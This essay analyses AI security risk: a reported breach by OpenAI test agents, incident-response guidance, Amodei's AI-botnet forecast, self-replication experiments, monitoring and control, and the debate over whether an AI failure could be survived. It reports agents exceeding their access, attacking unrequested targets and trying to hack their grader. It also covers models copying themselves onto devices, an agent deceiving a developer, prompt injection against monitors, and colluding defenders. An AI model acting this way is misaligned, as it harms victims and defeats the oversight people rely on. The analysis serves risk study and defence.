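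### A security response

OpenAI handled the breach much as a company handles one by human intruders. It isolated the experimental model, tightened its networks, brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and set rules for raising the alarm. When a severe alert goes off, staff should now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop and say so when a task is impossible, which has no equivalent in ordinary security because defenders can't retrain human intruders.

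In August the company also announced a pause of about two weeks in reinforcement learning, a form of training, for models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Microsoft had halted new Windows features for longer after the worms of the early 2000s, though it was repairing a product that millions of people already used.

OpenAI began a second, wider pause in September. It said it would stop all other training, evaluation and use of tools "for our most capable models" until it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent had contacted an outside chatbot during a training run on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. A newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a public version by 1 December, so the pause had probably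 ended by then. The company needed this second pause a month after the first, which suggests that the August repairs were not enough.

Before the breach, on 1 May, CISA (2026) and agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand published guidance for organisations adopting AI agents. In October the US standards agency NIST, with the National Security Agency and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents. The document uses the term "super intelligence" for AI because an executive order told federal agencies to do so, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

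The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. An agent that obeys an attacker's planted instruction does not meet this definition, because the attacker instructed it. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target. The July breach was both kinds of incident. An agent that made an unauthorised payment without breaking into anything might cause only a control incident.

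Much of the advice is standard security practice, such as giving agents as little access as possible, keeping logs they cannot alter and rehearsing a shutdown. Developers are also advised to expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in their defences. Before restarting, a developer should verify that the improved controls would have caught the original incident, for example by replaying it. OpenAI could hardly have met that standard on 7 July, when it resumed testing without understanding what the agents had been doing.

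The reporting duties are weaker. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that developers must still report cybersecurity incidents where existing law requires it, including to CISA and the police. Under the guidance, they should then also report control incidents and near misses to NIST and the National Security Agency, but this is voluntary, as is notifying the affected organisations where no other law requires it. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to report the most serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. It mainly covers incidents involving death, injury or a greater risk of catastrophe, so a breach like July's may fall outside it.

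Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect the ten practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, which could give the practices some force in lawsuits and insurance contracts. Parnes objects that the practices leave victims exposed. They ask developers to warn affected organisations and share timelines with them, but an organisation that hears after 84 days has lost most of the benefit of the warning. CISA has since issued advice for defenders. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reported the advice on 3 December, as government agencies and critical infrastructure faced more attacks that used AI.

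## Amodei's botnet warning: a misaligned AI as the attacker

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and they left alone most of what they could reach. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a more capable swarm (a large group of cooperating agents) with the same faults could do far more harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote on 12 September that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with ...". He thought the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

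### What Amodei forecast

Amodei gives two reasons for his worry. He says AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors. He also points to the July agents, which attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to break into the system that graded them. He concedes that they did minimal economic damage, but thinks more skilled agents that were equally misaligned could have caused a catastrophe.

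The forecast depends on agents continuing to improve at the recent pace, developers failing to correct this behaviour, and a swarm getting loose and staying loose. Amodei describes what such a swarm could do but gives no probability that this will happen. He expects the possible damage to keep growing if AI becomes more powerful without guardrails. His forecast window runs from March to September 2027.

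Amodei made the forecast to support a proposal that companies improve their models more slowly and let outside evaluators check their safety work. He also writes that a coordinated slowdown would let developers do this without losing commercial advantage, which would suit Anthropic because it is already among the leaders. That commercial interest doesn't make the forecast wrong, but he does not explain how a swarm would get from one company's servers to the whole internet. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, noted the lack of specifics and quoted Greg Notch of the security firm Expel, who called the idea "far-fetched".

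Some critics dispute that the July agents were misaligned. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said they did what OpenAI had trained them to do and communicated because training rewarded it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026). Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne, who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, blamed negligence. Anthropic similarly called its own incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures, Virtualization Review (2026) reported. Amodei nevertheless counts them as milder cases of the same problem.

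Both descriptions can be true. A system is misaligned in the sense used here if its training rewarded a behaviour its designers did not intend, and those designers may also have been negligent. The critics' point still matters for the remedy, because better training and containment might prevent a repeat without a deeper breakthrough.

The phrase "the entire internet" is the weakest part of the forecast. The internet is made up of many separate networks, whose equipment comes from different makers and runs different software. Misra said in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* that "diversity is a defense", since there is no central switch and no single operating system to compromise.

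The damage estimate does not depend on taking over everything, however. Rahul Madduluri, co-founder of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion. $300 billion is about 55 times as much, but an attacker who kept systems down for weeks instead of hours might conceivably cause that.

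### How botnets work and how police dismantle them

A botnet is a network of devices that someone controls without the owners' permission. Malicious software infects a home router, security camera or television box. The device appears to work normally while it waits for commands. The operator can have all the devices send spam at once, or flood a website with so much traffic that it stops responding.

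In 2016 criminals used Mirai, a botnet made up largely of cameras and routers, to attack Sony's PlayStation Network. The attack also overwhelmed Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and Amazon, PayPal and Twitter became unreachable for many users in the United States and Europe. Sony put its own loss at about $2.7 million in net revenue, according to Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*

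Police usually try to take over the servers that send a botnet its commands. In January 2021, police from eight countries took over the servers of Emotet, which criminals used to deliver other malware, including ransomware. In April they had the infected computers delete the program, but Emotet was back by November. Arrests have similar limits. Mirai's three creators pleaded guilty in 2017, but one of them had already published the code, and other criminals kept using it.

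GameOver Zeus was harder to dismantle because its infected computers passed orders to one another. It infected between 500,000 and a million machines, and its operators stole more than $100 million. In 2014 the FBI, foreign police and private researchers redirected the machines to servers they controlled, which was possible because every copy of the malware followed the same fixed rules for finding the others. The United States charged a Russian, Evgeniy Bogachev, with running the botnet, but he remained free in Russia.

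A botnet can also persist for years without doing much harm. Conficker, a worm that appeared in 2008, infected millions of Windows computers. Companies and researchers blocked the web addresses it would contact for instructions, and its makers did little with it. A decade later, hundreds of thousands of computers were still infected, and hardly anyone outside the security industry noticed.

### Evidence of AI that copies itself

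Mirai's program was tiny, and people directed it. An independent AI botnet would also have to run a model somewhere, and sceptics of Amodei's forecast argue that models are too big to move around easily and need too much computing power.

According to AISI, an AI that copies itself would have to obtain money or computing power, steal a copy of its model, install it on other computers and keep it running there. AISI tested five leading models on these tasks in 2025 and concluded that they were not yet a credible threat, but that they could do many of the tasks and were improving rapidly.

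Anthropic published its own experiments on 12 October 2026. Its researchers ran a Google model across 15 cheap Android television boxes, as The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* (2026) described. The model, which had about 26 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), worked slowly. Models also copied themselves across a simplified test network. According to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026), models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the separate tasks but could not complete the whole process reliably. GLM-5.2 and stronger models did complete it, after the researchers removed some security measures.

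No model in these tests was both small enough for cheap devices and capable enough to copy itself reliably. Anthropic expects one by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their past rate. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates models for AI developers and governments, told Engadget that his own estimate would have been the summer of 2027.

Outside experts disagreed about how much this proves. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, thought that running a small model on cheap televisions was no security crisis and saw "vendor exaggeration" (Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026)). Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who co-wrote a leading study of Mirai, told Engadget that he expects self-replicating models to appear, but he noted that Anthropic's test network was an imitation and the flaw the models used was trivial. Jessica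 Ji of Georgetown University said the likelihood of AI spreading on its own was unknown, "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed" (Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026)).

The forecast has also produced false alarms. In November, outages hit Microsoft, the bank JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the American aviation regulator. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, repeated a contact's theory that superintelligence might be responsible, although he was 98 per cent certain that the outages weren't cyberattacks. Investigators and the companies traced the outages to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity, and found no evidence of malicious AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026). Conversely, a real attack that looked like a router fault would be easy to miss.

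### Motive, cost and punishment

Unlike a ransomware gang, a misaligned AI may not need victims who can pay. But it would still need electricity, chips, network connections and people to maintain them, at least until machines could do that work. If it wrecked the power grid, it could shut itself down. An AI building a botnet would also have a reason to keep the infected devices working, because owners replace equipment that malfunctions.

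This dependence would restrain an AI only if its aims required it to keep running. An agent trying to finish one task might not act to preserve itself, and Amodei says the July agents sacrificed themselves for the group. An AI that planned ahead might hold back only until it no longer needed people. The dependence would also give little protection to a hospital or a small town whose failure did not affect the AI's supply of power or computers.

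Skilled attackers are scarce, which makes attacks expensive and protects potential victims. An AI attacker can copy itself instead of recruiting, so it doesn't have to negotiate with accomplices or pay them a share. AI already makes human attackers less dependent on skilled people. Anthropic (2026) described cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which people misused its models, and concluded that AI lets attackers work faster and against more targets with fewer resources.

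An AI attacker still needs computers to run on, though. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told Sabin that computing power is "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". An ordinary botnet costs its operator almost nothing, because the victims supply devices and electricity. A company that sells access to a model can watch for attacks and cut the attacker off. A downloadable model removes that check, but somebody still has to pay for the computers.

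If attacking each of a million real networks cost $168, the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against AISI's simulation, the total would be $168 million. A government could easily pay that, but an AI without an owner would have to earn or steal it. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told CBS News that an AI would need human help to greatly increase its computing power, because advanced chips are scarce and governments restrict their export.

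Hijacked devices might weaken the limit Lee describes. In 2025 a botnet called Kimwolf controlled more than 1.8 million Android devices, according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*. If 15 devices could run one copy of a small model, as in Anthropic's test, Kimwolf could have run 120,000 copies, a hundred times the number of agents that exchanged messages in July. Each copy would be much slower and less skilled than OpenAI's agents, since strong models don't fit on a television box. They need data centres, whose owners watch their electricity bills. Lee's limit depends on this gap between small and large models, and it becomes weaker as small models improve.

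Prison can't deter an AI system, but its developer can switch it off or retrain it. The threat of this may not deter it either. A system can't finish its tasks while it is off, so one that plans ahead could respond to the threat by hiding or copying itself elsewhere. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with technological risk, gives the example of an AI that arranges to run on a cloud provider's computers. Its developer could no longer switch it off, and whoever was paying for the computers might not know it was there.

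Punishment still works on the people a misaligned AI would depend on. If the AI needs someone to rent a building, open a bank account or install chips, the police can arrest these accomplices or persuade them to inform. Odlyzko made the same point about thieves who have to launder money. This protection would be weaker if AI systems could hire people who did not know whom they were working for.

### Independence, restricted exposure and recovery

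The variety of devices on the internet protects it partly because an attacker has to repeat the work for each kind. Bailey says that Mirai spread across different kinds of equipment, but that each new processor design required human work. If there were 1,000 kinds of device and adapting to each took an expert a week, one expert would need about 19 years, while 100 copies of an AI working at the same speed would need ten weeks. Variety would then only delay the attacker, although ten weeks is enough time to disconnect many of the devices.

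Copies of one model also share weaknesses, which can hurt defenders or attackers. If many companies use the same model to run their systems, one flaw could affect them all, much as the CrowdStrike update did. If the attackers are copies of one model, a defence that stops one should stop most of the others. An attacker could avoid this by using several models, and Anthropic thinks a swarm of different models on different hardware is the more realistic worst case.

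Restricted exposure may be the hardest limit for an AI to overcome, because a program cannot turn a valve by hand, and making more copies of itself does not give it physical access to a machine that is off the network.

Human approval is a weaker barrier because an AI can deceive the person giving it. AISI documented an agent that created fake identities and tried to manipulate a software developer into approving malicious code, according to Down To Earth's *Cyber attacks?*. Companies are also connecting agents to systems they once kept separate, so a misaligned agent could have legitimate access to a payment system and not need to break in.

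Recovery is harder if the attacker keeps interfering. Maersk rebuilt its network after NotPetya while the attackers left it alone. In September 2024, the FBI took control of a botnet of more than 200,000 devices that it linked to China, and the botnet's operators attacked the servers the FBI was using to clean the devices. The operators failed, but an AI could keep trying and changing its methods.

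A simple model shows when a self-copying system would persist. Let r be the average number of new devices that one infected device infects before somebody cleans it, when almost every device is still uninfected. If a share x of the vulnerable devices is already infected, only 1 − x of the attempts reach a new one. The botnet stops growing when each device replaces itself exactly once, so r × (1 − x) = 1, which gives

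x = 1 − 1/r

Suppose an infected device takes five days on average to infect another, and that a cleaned device can catch the infection again.

| Average days before somebody cleans a device | r | Share infected in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | None |
| 6 | 1.2 | 17% |
| 10 | 2 | 50% |
| 30 | 6 | 83% |

A slow replicator could therefore persist if owners neglect their devices, as owners of television boxes usually do. But with 30 days between cleanings, one infected device would take about twelve weeks to become a million, whereas Slammer spread in minutes. Anthropic says an AI worm on cheap hardware could take days to complete parts of the process, so defenders would have time to respond if they noticed it. A stronger system running in data centres would leave them much less time.

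People can also disconnect many machines at once, though this is expensive. The world economy produces roughly $300 billion a day. If shutting down much of the internet cut that by a tenth, ten days offline would cost $300 billion, about as much as the damage in Amodei's forecast. Governments would therefore hesitate to order a shutdown, and the delay would help the attacker. Clearing most of the infection and tolerating the rest would often be cheaper than a shutdown. Anthropic's researchers recommend preparing for a world in which such replicators "are here to stay". Slow replicators on cheap devices would then resemble Conficker, which survived for a long time and was mostly harmless.

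### Trusted defenders

Somebody has to notice an attack and respond to it before people can arrest accomplices, disconnect machines or restore backups. AI systems increasingly do that work, as they did at Hugging Face in July. People can't read alerts fast enough to keep up with attackers who work at machine speed, so defenders will probably rely on AI more.

The same models are useful to attackers. In January 2026 Anthropic described a project with a US national laboratory that used AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers could. In June it published measurements of how much language models speed up writing exploits for known flaws. GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face used to investigate the July breach, was the only downloadable model to complete Anthropic's full self-copying test in October.

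An AI defender can fail without joining the attackers. It may be unavailable, as the leading commercial models were when their safety filters blocked them from reading Hugging Face's attack logs. The supplier might also withdraw a model after discovering that copies of it were attacking people, which would leave customers without that defender during the attack.

An attacker can also mislead a monitoring model through prompt injection, because the model has to read text that the attacker wrote. An attacking copy of the same model might be especially good at this, as Gemini 4 Argon was against itself in Google DeepMind's tests.

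A defender can also share the attacker's blind spots, which makes extra monitors less valuable than they look. Suppose one monitor misses 5 per cent of malicious actions. If three monitors make independent mistakes, all three miss an action only 0.0125 per cent of the time. Now suppose that a tenth of each monitor's mistakes are ones that all three make together. The chance that all of them miss becomes

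0.1 × 5% + (0.9 × 5%)³ ≈ 0.51%

This is about 40 times worse, and adding more monitors of the same kind can never bring it below 0.5 per cent. Products from three different security companies may have this problem if the companies all rent the same model.

The most serious possibility is that the defending AI has unintended aims of its own. A monitor with such aims could ignore what it detects. A system that installs patches could do much more harm, because it can change the software on every machine it protects. The NotPetya attackers had to break into a supplier to get that kind of access, whereas customers would give it to a misaligned defender voluntarily.

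Organisations can reduce this danger by splitting up the work. One model can write patches while a different company's model checks them, and ordinary code can enforce rules that neither model can change. Redwood Research has proposed using an older, weaker model to watch a stronger one, reasoning that the weaker model is probably incapable of sophisticated deception. However, the weaker model may not understand what the stronger one is doing. People can investigate the cases it flags, but only if there are few of them.

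Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) calls well-directed AI systems "among our best tools" against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. His company sells such systems, but the experience at Hugging Face supports his claim. Defending models are valuable only while they are trustworthy, and a company has no simple test for that. A good record is some evidence, but a model that concealed its aims would also have a good record until it acted.

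### Whether separate AI systems would act together

The July breach is the best evidence that AI systems can cooperate without being told to, since nearly all the agents active on the message exchange joined the attack and they were copies of two different models. It also gives evidence that cooperation isn't automatic, since some agents refused and most of those OpenAI launched never joined the exchange, although many probably never found it. All the agents faced the same test and scorer, so they had a common reason to help one another. A monitoring model has a different task, and nobody has shown that the cooperation would extend to it. If Misra is right that training rewarded communication, training without that reward might produce less cooperation.

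Models from the same developer can also respond differently to the same kind of situation. The security firm Sophos reports that the three Claude models in Anthropic's incidents behaved differently once there were signs that the targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that it had reached live systems and kept attacking. Three cases are too few to show how often models would differ in this way.

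There is less evidence about the defending side. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the agents' viewpoint during the July investigation, which may have been ordinary imitation of the text it was reading. But a model that excuses what it reads is a poor monitor, whether or not it intends to help the agents.

Companies could measure part of the problem by giving several models the same records of known attacks and comparing how many each one misses. If a model misses more attacks by its own copies than by other models of similar skill, it should not monitor its copies. The comparison would not reveal a model that behaved well because it recognised the test.

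### A limited loss, and what an unlimited one would need

A loss of hundreds of billions of dollars would be severe but limited. Healey estimates that the worms of 1999 to 2004 caused losses of about that size, and Hurricane Katrina cost about $200 billion in today's money. A loss of $300 billion, or one day of the world's output, would be about twenty times what cyber insurers collect in premiums each year, so most victims would have to bear their own losses or ask their governments for help. Many firms would fail, and some people would die if hospitals lost their systems. Countries could repair the damage and change their rules afterwards, as they have after wars and pandemics that cost far more.

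The loss would have no such limit only if it kept growing faster than people could repair it. Attackers could cause this by destroying what repairs depend on. A company whose computers fail can call Microsoft, but if electricity, telephones and payments fail together across many countries, the engineers can't coordinate or buy parts. Physical damage would prolong the failure. Factories can take a year or more to build a large power transformer, so destroying hundreds at once would do harm that no backup could reverse. But an attacker would have to get past the protective equipment at many separate sites, which is much harder than infecting television boxes.

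A misaligned AI could also cause harm that continues after people switch it off, and the usual example is an engineered disease. Making one would require laboratories, materials and probably human helpers, so an AI that controlled the internet would still have most of the work to do.

A third route is a lasting loss of human control. If AI systems ran the power grid, the banks and the security services, switching them off could do as much harm as leaving them on. People might then lose the ability to change course even if the systems did little visible damage. This would not require a botnet, because companies and governments would have installed the systems themselves.

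Many people who expect an unlimited loss do not specify how it would happen. *Security Mindset*, an online essay by a security tester with more than twenty years' experience, contrasts AI with the breach at the retailer TJX, whose share price soon recovered. The writer expects an advanced misaligned AI to kill everyone or leave people in an unrecoverable condition. He admits that he cannot describe the chain of events and is relying on intuition from years of seeing how hard it is to secure even simple websites. His experience is good evidence that AI developers will make mistakes, but much weaker evidence of how bad the worst mistake would be, since the websites he tested kept failing and the companies that owned them mostly survived.

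## Whether an AI failure could be survived

Societies recover from most disasters, including some that cost far more than any cyberattack. After an unrecoverable loss, people cannot return to their earlier position or try again. OpenAI's comparison with cybersecurity works only if AI is very unlikely to cause such a loss, and researchers disagree about whether the risk is that low.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks safety measures can only delay such a disaster. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard University who also works for OpenAI, argued in January 2025 that humanity can survive a misaligned superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person. He made the argument in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory.

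### Why Yampolskiy wants zero failures

Cybersecurity aims to reduce the number of successful attacks. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) argue that AI safety must ensure that no attack succeeds, and that this is impossible. (The listed co-author is Microsoft's spellchecker, credited as a joke.) Yampolskiy repeated the claim in a 2019 journal article. The argument has four premises.

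1. Every security system eventually fails. Yampolskiy calls this the Fundamental Theorem of Security.
2. One failure of a superintelligent system could cost everyone everything.
3. Nobody would get a second chance, so people could not learn from the failure.
4. Failure is all or nothing. A company can lose a little of its data, but people either control a superintelligence or they do not.

Yampolskiy supports the claim that every system fails with a long list of forged signatures, picked locks and escapes from maximum-security prisons. The claim is reasonable, and Odlyzko would accept it for computers. But people still use signatures and locks, so it doesn't show that AI differs from cybersecurity. His argument depends on the idea that a single AI failure could be final. Otherwise, society could absorb an AI failure as it absorbs a bank robbery. Yampolskiy accepts this for narrow AI, meaning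 systems built for one kind of task, whose failures he puts "at the same level of importance as in general cybersecurity".

His evidence about AI also concerns ordinary failures. The paper lists 16 between 1959 and 2016, and he sees an exponential trend in them. The trend is doubtful because ten date from 2015 and 2016, when he was writing and newspapers had started to report such failures. The entries range from a phone assistant that began calling its user "Ambulance" to a factory robot that killed a man. They show that AI systems fail often and sometimes fatally, but not that any failure would be impossible to recover from.

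Narrow AI has also become harder to tell apart from the dangerous kind. Yampolskiy counted a system as narrow if it couldn't do a different kind of work without being redesigned. Today's language models write code, summarise contracts and book travel, so they are not narrow, but they are not superintelligent either. Their failures have been partial so far. Even in the July breach, some agents refused to join, and people regained control. Yampolskiy's argument therefore applies only to systems so powerful that one failure would be final, and he doesn't say how anyone would recognise the first such system.

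"Eventually" is also vague. Aircraft carrying nuclear weapons have crashed and burned, but no nuclear weapon has ever produced an accidental nuclear explosion. Yampolskiy tells anyone whose security has not yet failed to "just wait longer", and no record, however long, could refute that. But whether a failure is 20 years or 20,000 years away matters a great deal to a society deciding what to build.

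### How a small yearly chance adds up

If a $300 billion attack like the one Amodei fears has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, it costs an average of $3 billion a year, or about 0.003 per cent of world output. Society would face a large bill roughly once a century and recover to about where it was. The average is hard to estimate because a few extreme attacks can account for most of the losses, but governments can still treat it as a running cost, as they do with floods.

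An unrecoverable loss has no good years after it to spread the cost over. The useful figure is the chance of avoiding it. If the yearly chance of the loss is h, the chance of avoiding it for n years is

(1 − h)^n

At an annual risk of 1 per cent, society has a 61 per cent chance of lasting 50 years without the loss and a 37 per cent chance of lasting 100. At 0.1 per cent, it has a 95 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, but only a 61 per cent chance of lasting 500. If the annual risk never falls, the chance of avoiding the loss forever is zero, however small the risk is, so Yampolskiy is right about that case.

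If the risk instead keeps falling, with h halving every T years, the yearly chances for the whole future add up to about 1.44 × h × T. With h at 1 per cent and T at ten years, the total is 0.144, and the chance of never suffering the loss is e^(−0.144), or about 87 per cent.

| How a 1% yearly chance changes | Avoids the loss for 50 years | For 100 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 61% | 37% | 0% |
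| Halves every 50 years | 70% | 58% | 49% |
| Halves every 20 years | 79% | 76% | 75% |
| Halves every 10 years | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| Halves every 5 years | 93% | 93% | 93% |

Society can therefore tolerate an unrecoverable risk permanently only if the risk keeps shrinking quickly, rather than staying low but constant. The danger is also concentrated early. If the chance of failure halves every ten years, half of the total risk falls in the first ten.

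A figure in Barak's post shows such progress in commercial aviation, where deaths per passenger-kilometre fell about a hundredfold in 50 years, or by half every seven and a half years. A yearly risk of 1 per cent that fell as fast would leave a 90 per cent chance of never suffering the loss. But airlines made much of that progress by investigating crashes, and nobody could investigate an unrecoverable AI failure. The aviation rate is also measured per kilometre, not per year. If people used AI twice as much every time engineers made it twice as safe, the yearly risk would not fall. Barak doubts that aviation is a good guide, because AI developers do not have 50 years.

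The risk may also rise before it falls. Suppose it starts at 0.1 per cent a year, doubles every two years for a decade as AI systems become more capable, and then halves every ten years. The risk peaks at 3.2 per cent, so the chance of never suffering the loss is 58 per cent, much lower than in the example that started at 1 per cent.

Nobody knows the real figures, and a safe record provides evidence about them very slowly. If someone starts out thinking that a constant yearly risk of 1 per cent is as likely as one of 0.1 per cent, four safe years should raise her confidence in the lower figure from 50 to 51 per cent. Fifty safe years should raise it to only 61 per cent.

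### North Korea as a misaligned power

Yampolskiy compares AI systems with people, who remain dangerous despite thousands of years of laws, religion and punishment. He writes that society can at best reduce human misbehaviour to a level it can survive. He adds that people usually lie, steal and kill in proportion to what they can get away with. What they can get away with depends on how much power they have compared with everyone else, and Barak builds his reply on the same idea.

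Barak argues that the harm a misaligned agent can do depends on its power relative to others, not its absolute power. His example is Kim Jong Un, whom he calls one of the most misaligned people who ever lived. North Korea has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs, and probably chemical and biological weapons. Two hundred years ago, a country with that arsenal might have ruled the world. Today North Korea is a pariah that ranks 178th in income per person, because other countries are far stronger. Barak writes that a misaligned superintelligence with no rivals would doom humanity, but one among many would not necessarily do so.

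He treats computing power as a rough measure of intelligence and divides its uses into attack, defence and ordinary business. Today, far more resources go into policing and defence than criminals, terrorists and rogue states have. If AI makes both sides more effective, defenders should be able to preserve roughly the present balance as long as they keep that lead.

A small formula shows how large a lead they need. Let s be the share of the world's computing power that misaligned AI controls, f the fraction of the remainder that its owners spend on defence, and k the number of units of defence needed to stop one unit of attack. The defence holds when

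f × (1 − s) > k × s

If defenders spend 10 per cent of their computing power on defence, and one unit of defence stops one unit of attack, they can withstand misaligned AI that controls up to 9 per cent of all computing power. If stopping each unit of attack takes ten units of defence, the limit falls to 1 per cent, and if it takes a hundred, to 0.1 per cent. Barak's conclusion therefore depends on defence needing only modestly more computing power than attack, and on misaligned AI controlling a small share of the total.

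Barak gives several reasons to expect a modest k. Killing a thousand people in one attack is harder than killing the same number in many small ones, so he thinks the difficulty rises steeply for an attacker who wants to harm everyone. He also suspects that attackers often lack something other than intelligence. More intelligence could have helped the defenders at Pearl Harbor and on 11 September 2001, while the attackers might not have attacked if they had foreseen the consequences. He rejects the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which holds that at some level of technology civilisation will be devastated by default. Barak argues that aligned systems would usually discover a dangerous technology first, and that the lockdowns of 2020 showed governments can act drastically when they have to. But he doesn't claim that safety is guaranteed, and he accepts that a misaligned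 superintelligence could do massive harm.

### The objections to Barak, and his answers

Barak also posted the essay on an online forum, where readers who work on AI safety disputed both numbers. One objected that every dangerous technology is a separate chance to fail. Defenders would have to counter each one in time, and superintelligent systems might produce many within a few years. With ten such technologies and a 95 per cent chance of countering each, defenders would survive all ten only about 60 per cent of the time.

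Barak answered that attackers do not have an infinite advantage. He was imagining misaligned systems as outmatched as North Korea is by the United States, rather than as evenly matched as Russia and the United States are in nuclear weapons. The critic agreed that the advantage was finite but did not find that reassuring, because deflecting an asteroid also takes a finite effort and nobody could have done it in 1825.

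In an exchange about engineered diseases, Barak thought that 5,000 experts working on defence would have a good chance against 50 trying to do as much damage as possible, which puts k below 100. His critic thought k could be well above 100 for some biological attacks, and added that defeating an AI would be little comfort after it had killed nine-tenths of humanity. Another reader thought such an attack would be too hard to carry out and that defenders could counter it. Barak replied that he was no biologist and was not sure that either side was limited by intelligence. The history of cyberattacks does not settle this, because computer networks are a poor guide to how fast people can develop and distribute a vaccine.

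The pandemic is also weaker evidence than Barak suggests. A commenter pointed out that lockdowns worked partly because the virus was not deadlier, and that the world spent vastly more on its response than it would cost to start a pandemic.

Other readers doubted that s would stay small. Countries differ, so one having a ruler like Kim Jong Un does not mean the rest will. But AI systems can be copies of a single model, as most of the July agents were, and developers who fail to align one model may fail to align others for the same reason. A flaw in a model that runs in thousands of data centres could raise s from almost nothing to a large fraction at once, and some of the copies might be working as defenders.

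Barak expects companies to prevent this out of self-interest, because an AI that doesn't follow instructions is of little use to customers. This reasoning holds for unreliable systems, which lose customers quickly, but not for a system that hides its aims.

North Korea also differs from an AI in ways that make it easier to contain. It has borders, a capital and a government that wants to survive, so other countries know where it is and can threaten it. It cannot copy itself onto their computers. Containment has not stopped it from doing harm, however. The FBI blamed North Korean hackers for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025. The world tolerates such harm, much as it tolerates ransomware.

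Better AI helps defenders only if they can use it, and in July Hugging Face could not use the leading American models. On the weekend of the attack, the owners of most of the world's computing power were on the defenders' side, but the attackers had the stronger models. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that frustration over Hugging Face's lack of access led Nvidia to launch the Open Secure AI Alliance, in which more than 40 organisations pledged to share open security tools.

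### Resilience instead of prevention

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that superintelligence is a useful idea. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in charge. They agree that AI will keep becoming more capable, but think society should focus on keeping capable systems from gaining power, whereas people who fear superintelligence mostly try to ensure that powerful systems have the right aims.

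Narayanan and Kapoor take much of their method from cybersecurity. They recommend least privilege, the rule that a person or program should have only the access its job requires, along with monitoring, automatic cut-offs and actions that people can reverse. They also want most defences placed where attacks land rather than inside the AI model. A model has no way to determine whether a persuasive email it writes is for marketing or fraud, so refusing to write it would annoy honest users and barely slow criminals. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work no matter who or what wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same defences to protect against a misaligned AI, which would have to get past the same filters and permissions as a human attacker.

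Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk could be zero and that research could establish this. They think it may be like the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements settled whether it would. Under the survival formula, someone who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the yearly hazard is 1 per cent, and otherwise no hazard, would expect a 96 per cent chance of getting through 50 years. Narayanan and Kapoor would object to this calculation, because they think nobody has a comparable set of past events, or a precise enough model, to justify any such number. That is a fair criticism of the inputs, but it doesn't affect the conclusion that a constant yearly risk above zero makes a catastrophe almost certain eventually.

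The comparison with an asteroid is flawed, however, because an AI system may behave better during a test, while observing an asteroid does not change its orbit. In the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a set of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that behaviour which undermines human control is now a major problem for safety testing in practice. More research may therefore not settle the question as neatly as more telescope observations did.

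Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem. They argue that developers can look inside a model, that AI can help to detect lies, and that a company would not give a system important responsibilities until it had proved itself in minor ones. The main criticism is that this last step assumes a system has only the access people grant it, and that its behaviour in small matters predicts its behaviour in large ones. The July agents were in a test and had no responsibilities, yet they got access to Hugging Face's credentials without being granted it. A system with hidden aims would also have good reason to do well in minor jobs, so that it would be given important ones.

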